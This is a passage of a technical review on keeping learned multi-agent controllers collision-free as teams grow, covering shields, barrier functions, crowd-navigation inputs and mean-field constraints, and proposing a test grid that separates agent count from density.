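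In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) start each agent with its own shield, which checks a fixed number of steps ahead. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one, which splits again when they separate. The merged shield checks all of its members' actions jointly, which avoids the problem with checking agents in pairs.

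The amount of computation rises again when all the agents gather in one place, because their shields then merge into a single centralised one, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. With six possible actions per agent, as in their main test, 4 agents have 1,296 combinations of actions per step, and 12 agents have about 2.2 billion. Xiao and colleagues reduce the work by considering only states reachable in the next few steps, but they do not analyse how the computing time grows.

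Xiao and colleagues tested the shields with 4, 8 and 12 agents. With known dynamics there were no collisions at any size, and a filter based on barrier functions did equally well. Policies that had only a safety penalty in the reward did much worse. In the task where agents spread out to separate targets, the average number of collisions with one learning algorithm rose from 1.3 with 4 agents to 10.0 with 8 and 38.2 with 12. Collisions rose faster than the number of pairs of agents (6, 28 and 66), from 0.22 per pair to 0.36 and 0.58. The paper does not state whether a new policy was trained at each size, so the results are evidence that shields work in teams of up to 12, but not that a policy learned with 4 agents carries over to larger teams.

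In another experiment, the shields relied on a model of the dynamics that the agents had first learned from 300,000 recorded runs. When the number of agents rose from 4 to 8, the safety rate (here, the share of time steps that were safe) fell by no more than 5% and stayed above 90%. For policies with only a safety penalty, it fell by 10% in one task and 20% in the other.

Xiao and colleagues tested the same kind of shield with known dynamics and with a learned model, which comes close to isolating the benefit of exact equations. The shield allowed no collisions with the known dynamics but some with the learned model. However, they also removed the agents' braking action in the experiment with the learned model, which could account for part of the difference. Their safety proof doesn't cover errors that build up in the learned model.

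### Merging the neighbours' conditions

Zinage, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation*, combine a learned policy with a model-based filter that steps in only when needed. Each agent simulates its policy a few steps ahead using the equations of motion. If it predicts a collision, it switches to a predictive controller whose barrier includes the control limits. To keep the computation small in a crowd, they merge the barriers for all neighbours into one:

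h_c = −log(Σ e^(−βh_j))

with β = 50. Their formula also includes similar terms for the control limits. Divided by β, the result is a smooth approximation of the smallest h_j, so the most dangerous neighbour dominates. One merged condition took about half to two thirds of the computing time of separate ones.

Merging does not create a solution where none exists. Agent A in the corridor has a barrier of 1 with each of its two neighbours, and the merged value, divided by β, is 0.99. Accelerating to the right raises one barrier as fast as it lowers the other, so the merged value falls at 2 per second whatever A does. With α = 1, the left side of the condition is −2 + 0.99 = −1.01, so the condition fails.

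Zinage and colleagues nevertheless report no collisions in teams of up to 1,024 agents, either in an empty 10 m by 10 m square or in a maze of the same size. They also counted how often the predictive controller had to step in after training with different numbers of agents. The table gives the counts for the maze.

| Agents in training | 256 in test | 512 in test | 1,024 in test |
|---|---|---|---|
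| 4 | 21 | 73 | 280 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The policy trained with 4 agents used the backup far more often than the other two. It also had 18 deadlocks in the largest team, while the others had none. This supports the view that a policy trained in a very small team is less safe in a crowd, and that a check before acting can compensate. However, the policy did not obviously get worse per encounter. When the number of agents in the same space increased from 256 to 1,024, interventions rose about 13-fold, while the number of pairs rose 16-fold.

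The evidence is too weak to support the claim of "100% collision avoidance". Zinage and colleagues ran 5 trials per experiment, and 5 trials without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with collisions in up to 45% of runs. The researchers do not prove that the predictive controller always has a solution, and their method requires known dynamics. They also did not test the same policy without the filter, so the results do not show how many collisions the filter prevented.

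## Can learned constraints be made to hold in larger groups?

Designers can prevent some of the worst failures in crowds by changing the inputs to an agent's network and training it at several densities. However, the most detailed test of this approach used one robot in crowds only about a third denser than those in training. State-action barriers let an agent check whether an action is safe without a dynamics model, and population-level constraints limit the density of a whole swarm. Neither yet guarantees that every pair of agents will stay apart as a team grows.

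### Inputs that change little as the crowd grows

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal train a robot to move among simulated pedestrians, and they blame two quantities that change with crowd size. The first is the scaling of the network's inputs. Standard training code divides each input by its spread in the data so far, which is near zero for the unused slots described earlier. When a pedestrian later fills one of those slots, an ordinary distance becomes an extreme value. The second is the social cost, a penalty for coming close to people, which grows with the crowd because it is summed over pedestrians.

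Suppose a robot is rewarded 0.10 for each step towards its goal, minus a social penalty of 0.03 for each person nearby. With two people nearby, a step gains 0.04, but with five it loses 0.05, so the robot learns to stand still. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal multiply the social penalty by a factor that falls as more people come near. In this example, a factor of 0.4 for five people would reduce the penalty to 0.06, the same as for two people, and make moving worthwhile again. They keep the separate penalty for collisions at full weight.

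To stabilise the inputs, they combine the cap on listed pedestrians with a few summary figures for the wider crowd, such as the number of people within several radii and their average relative velocity. Each figure has fixed upper and lower limits. The number of pedestrians varies at random between 11 and 16 during training.

With 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in over 99% of episodes, but in roughly one in eight episodes it hit someone before arriving. The researchers report a lead of more than 60 percentage points in safe arrivals over learned methods, but this applies only to SARL and DS-RNN, the two weak attention-based methods. LSTM-RL, a recurrent network with the same inputs, came much closer and matched the hand-written method ORCA.

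The table gives the share of episodes with a safe arrival for several versions.

| Version | 15 pedestrians | 19 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| Social cost without the scaling factor | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| No social cost | 95.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| LSTM-RL (same inputs, no social cost) | 85.8% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| Nearest pedestrians, but not in order of distance | 27.0% | 19.2% | 14.8% |

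Most of the benefit comes from the inputs. The robot did better than ORCA in the densest crowd even without any social cost. The scaled social cost added about 7 points there, but results for the version without it varied by about as much between training runs. No version trained with a single crowd size, so the experiments do not show how much randomly varying the crowd size during training helped.

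Limiting the list to the nearest pedestrians fixes the number of inputs, but their values still change with density. In an evenly spread crowd, the distance to the tenth-nearest person, for example, is inversely proportional to the square root of density. Going from 16 to 21 pedestrians brings that person about 13% closer. At 32 times the training density, as in the most crowded GCBF+ test with double integrators, the tenth neighbour would be less than a fifth as far away as in training, so the network would receive distances that were rare in training.

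A single robot among pedestrians is also an easier case than a team of learners, because the pedestrians follow a fixed rule rather than a network that may fail in a crowd. The method relies on penalties instead of a barrier.

### Training with more agents or in less space

Varying the traffic in training has helped elsewhere. *MADRaS* (2020) describes a driving simulator in which a car trained among varying numbers of other cars. It then drove with a high success rate among both fewer and more cars than it had trained with. In *TorchDriveEnv* (2024), a benchmark for simulated driving, cars trained alone did not generalise to traffic, but cars trained in traffic did reasonably well both in traffic and alone.

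A curriculum over team size would go further by starting with a few agents and adding more as the policy improves. Its main drawback is the computing resources it needs, as the memory limit on Def-MARL's training showed.

Shrinking the training area would create crowded neighbourhoods with less computation. Sixteen agents in a square with sides of 1 have the same density as the 1,024 agents in the most crowded two-dimensional GCBF+ test. With a sensing radius of 0.5, each would start with about 7 neighbours on average, compared with 0.4 in the original training and about 12 in the test. Eight agents would not be enough, however small the square, because each could have at most seven neighbours. Training in a small square might also miss congestion that needs more space to build up, so tests with large teams would still be needed.

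### From one obstacle to a hundred targets

A policy can also transfer to a large group if its task stays the same size. *Decentralized Shepherding of Non-Cohesive Swarms Through Cluttered Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Punzo, Napolitano and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated herder to drive one target past one rectangular obstacle and into a goal region, then ran the same policy on 10 herders with 100 targets and three obstacles. The herders brought every target to the goal in 99.7% of 1,000 episodes, compared with 99.3% for a single herder and target.

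The transfer works because each herder's network always takes six inputs, the coordinates of the herder, one target and the nearest obstacle. A hand-written rule selects the target farthest from the goal among those closer to that herder than to any other. Adding herders and targets means this rule has more distances to compare, but the number of inputs to the network stays the same.

The review *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026), written by a co-author of the shepherding study, describes the resulting trajectories as collision-free. This is little evidence about learned safety constraints, because the policy did not learn to avoid collisions. Its reward covers staying near the target, moving the target towards the goal and saving effort. The simulation's equations of motion include a force that pushes herders and targets away from obstacles, and the policy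 learns how to avoid getting stuck behind them.

The layout also excludes the hardest situations. Punzo and colleagues keep the obstacles far enough apart that no agent is ever within the repulsion range of two at once, so no agent gets caught between them. They define success as the targets arriving, and they do not report the distance between herders. The study supports the design principle that a network that handles one small task at a time can keep working as the group grows. But collision avoidance cannot always be split into separate small tasks, as the agent caught between two others showed.

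### Barriers that store safe actions

An ordinary barrier scores only states, which is why an agent needs the dynamics to check an action. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, score the state and the action together. Their function Q(x, u) is zero or negative when action u is acceptable in state x, which reverses the sign convention for h. It comes with a set of safe states, all of which satisfy the original constraint, and it must meet two conditions:

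- in every safe state, at least one permitted action has Q ≤ 0;
- every permitted action with Q ≤ 0 leads to another safe state.

An agent that starts in a safe state and takes only actions with Q ≤ 0 stays safe. Its filter chooses the best of these actions for the task, without using the equations of motion.

In the corridor example, the agent and its neighbour are 6 m apart and closing at 6 m/s, and the neighbour is braking fully. If Q is the amount by which the agent's action fails the rate condition, then Q is 1 when the agent brakes at 1 m/s², 0 at 1.67 m/s² and −0.5 at 2 m/s². A network that had learned these values could reject braking at 1 m/s² without calculating the effect of the brakes.

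Q can be learned by trial and error. He and colleagues train a network on recorded transitions to satisfy

Q(x, u) = max( c(x), min over u⁺ of Q(x⁺, u⁺) )

where c is positive if the state violates the constraint, x⁺ is the next state and u⁺ is the next action. The intended solution is the worst violation from now on if the agent takes action u and then acts as well as possible. DGPPO's value function instead assumes that the agents keep following their current policy. He and colleagues offer no safety guarantee for this version because the learning error could be arbitrarily large.

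They prove guarantees for two other versions, which start with more knowledge. One learns from a controller that is already safe in some region, such as an emergency brake. The other starts from a valid ordinary barrier and uses recorded transitions to convert it into Q. If the learned Q is never wrong by more than ε, the second version is safe provided that the designer tightens the original constraint by

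2βε / (1 − β)

and relaxes the filter's threshold from zero to (1 + β)ε / (1 − β). Here β is the share of its safety margin that the system must keep from one step to the next.

This correction can be large. If the barrier measures distance and Q is wrong by up to 1 cm, the designer has to add 2 cm of clearance when β is 0.5 and 18 cm when it is 0.9. With the time step of 0.03 seconds and the α of 1 used in *GCBF+*, β would be about 0.97 and the extra clearance about 65 cm.

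The error bound must also hold for every state and action that the theorem covers. For a team, these would include crowded neighbourhoods, so measuring the error among 8 agents would not be enough. The theory of He and colleagues covers one system with one controller and a fixed set of state variables, and their simulations are of vehicle control. In a team, the next state also depends on what the neighbours do, so Q would have to include their actions or assume a policy for them. It would also have to handle a changing set of neighbours. A state-action barrier could give a method like DGPPO the run-time check it lacks, but the check would be only as reliable as the network's values in crowds unlike those it was trained on.

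### Constraints on the whole population

For very large swarms, engineers can replace the list of agents with a density ρ, the share of the swarm per unit of area at each point. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan (2024), in *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, applied the barrier idea to this description. A function H(ρ) is non-negative when the swarm as a whole is acceptable, and the controller must satisfy the usual rate condition

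H′ + α(H) ≥ 0

One such condition covers the whole swarm, whereas a separate barrier for each pair would require 4,950 conditions for 100 agents. The constraints in this line of work are written by hand and use known dynamics, but the controller they correct could be learned.

The drawback is that a constraint on the population limits only averages. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) shows that one natural constraint on crowding is equivalent to limiting the probability that two agents drawn at random are too close. Suppose the limit is 0.001. A team of 8 has 28 pairs, so on average about 0.03 pairs could be too close at any moment. A team of 1,024 has 523,776 pairs, so about 524 could be too close. The average agent would then have about one neighbour inside its safety distance, even though the swarm satisfies the constraint.

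Gao and colleagues also cap the density at every point, which is enough to satisfy the limit on random pairs. But ρ is a share of the swarm, so the same cap allows 128 times as many agents per unit of area in a team of 1,024 as in a team of 8. To maintain the same spacing, a designer would have to halve the cap each time N doubles. Checking such a constraint may take no more work in a larger team, but a fixed limit becomes weaker as agents are added.

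The early versions suit agents that can change velocity instantly. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Nurbekyan and Wu Fung, 2026) extends the method to agents that control their acceleration, whose actions affect a position constraint only through the constraint's second derivative. In a simulation, 100 agents had to pass a circular obstacle. The swarm crossed the obstacle without the filter. With the filter, every agent stayed outside it at all recorded times, although the smallest reported clearance was only 0.000001 units.

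Nurbekyan and Wu Fung's filter solves for all the accelerations together, subject to only two conditions, one on closeness to the obstacle and one on crowding within the swarm. The crowding measure is an average over all pairs, with a limit of 0.35. Two agents at the same point would add only 0.0002 to it, so Nurbekyan and Wu Fung state that the experiments do not establish a minimum separation for every pair. They also put no limit on the agents' acceleration, so the filter may require more braking than a real vehicle can produce.

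Constraints on the density may also not carry over exactly to individual agents. Gao and colleagues prove that their agent-level controls approach the ideal ones as the number of agents goes to infinity and the communication radius shrinks to zero. In practice, a controller has to estimate the density from a finite number of positions and convert its solution into commands for each agent. According to di Bernardo, the errors from these two steps "remain largely unquantified", and his group is still developing the safety filter. Population-level constraints therefore seem better suited to preventing congestion than collisions, and agents would still need a rule for avoiding their immediate neighbours.

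### A test that separates number from density

In most of the tests that showed a sharp decline, team size and density rose together. Testing different combinations of the two can separate their effects. For example, if a policy was trained with 8 agents in a square with sides of 4, the table gives the side length needed for each combination.

| Agents | Density 0.5 (as in training) | Density 2 | Density 8 |
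|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 128 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 512 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

The number of agents varies within each column and the density varies within each row, with the other held fixed. The usual fixed-area test follows the diagonal through the three squares with sides of 4, from 8 agents to 128.

The sensing radius, the length of the runs and the typical distance to a goal should also stay the same throughout. Testers should record how many neighbours the agents actually have, which can be fewer than the density suggests. With a sensing radius of 0.5, eight agents in a square with sides of 1 start with about 3.4 neighbours each, well below the 6.3 expected in open space at that density. Tests should include both random layouts and harder ones, such as agents crossing a circle to opposite points.

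If safety falls, comparisons within the same grid can help explain why. Testers can run a hand-written method to see how difficult the crowd is for any controller. Where training at the higher density is practical, they can also test a policy trained there to see how much of the decline comes from the change in conditions since training. If the method has a run-time check, they can compare results with the check on and off.

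The main result for each setting should be the share of runs in which no agent collides, counted directly, with the safety rate and reaching rate reported beside it. An agent that collides should stop there and not count as having reached its goal. If 300 runs pass without a collision, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would have one. Testing all 12 settings this way would take 3,600 runs.

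These runs should use the exact network that will be deployed, because training the same design again can give a very different result. In the pedestrian test, the version without a cap on its inputs averaged 25.4% with 17 pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points across five training runs.

The grid can also provide a limit to use after deployment. If a policy passes with up to six neighbours in range and fails with ten, each agent can count its neighbours and slow down, or switch to a more cautious controller, before the count exceeds six. The count is a crude warning because six fast neighbours can be more dangerous than ten slow ones. An aircraft that cannot stop would also need the warning much earlier than a ground robot.
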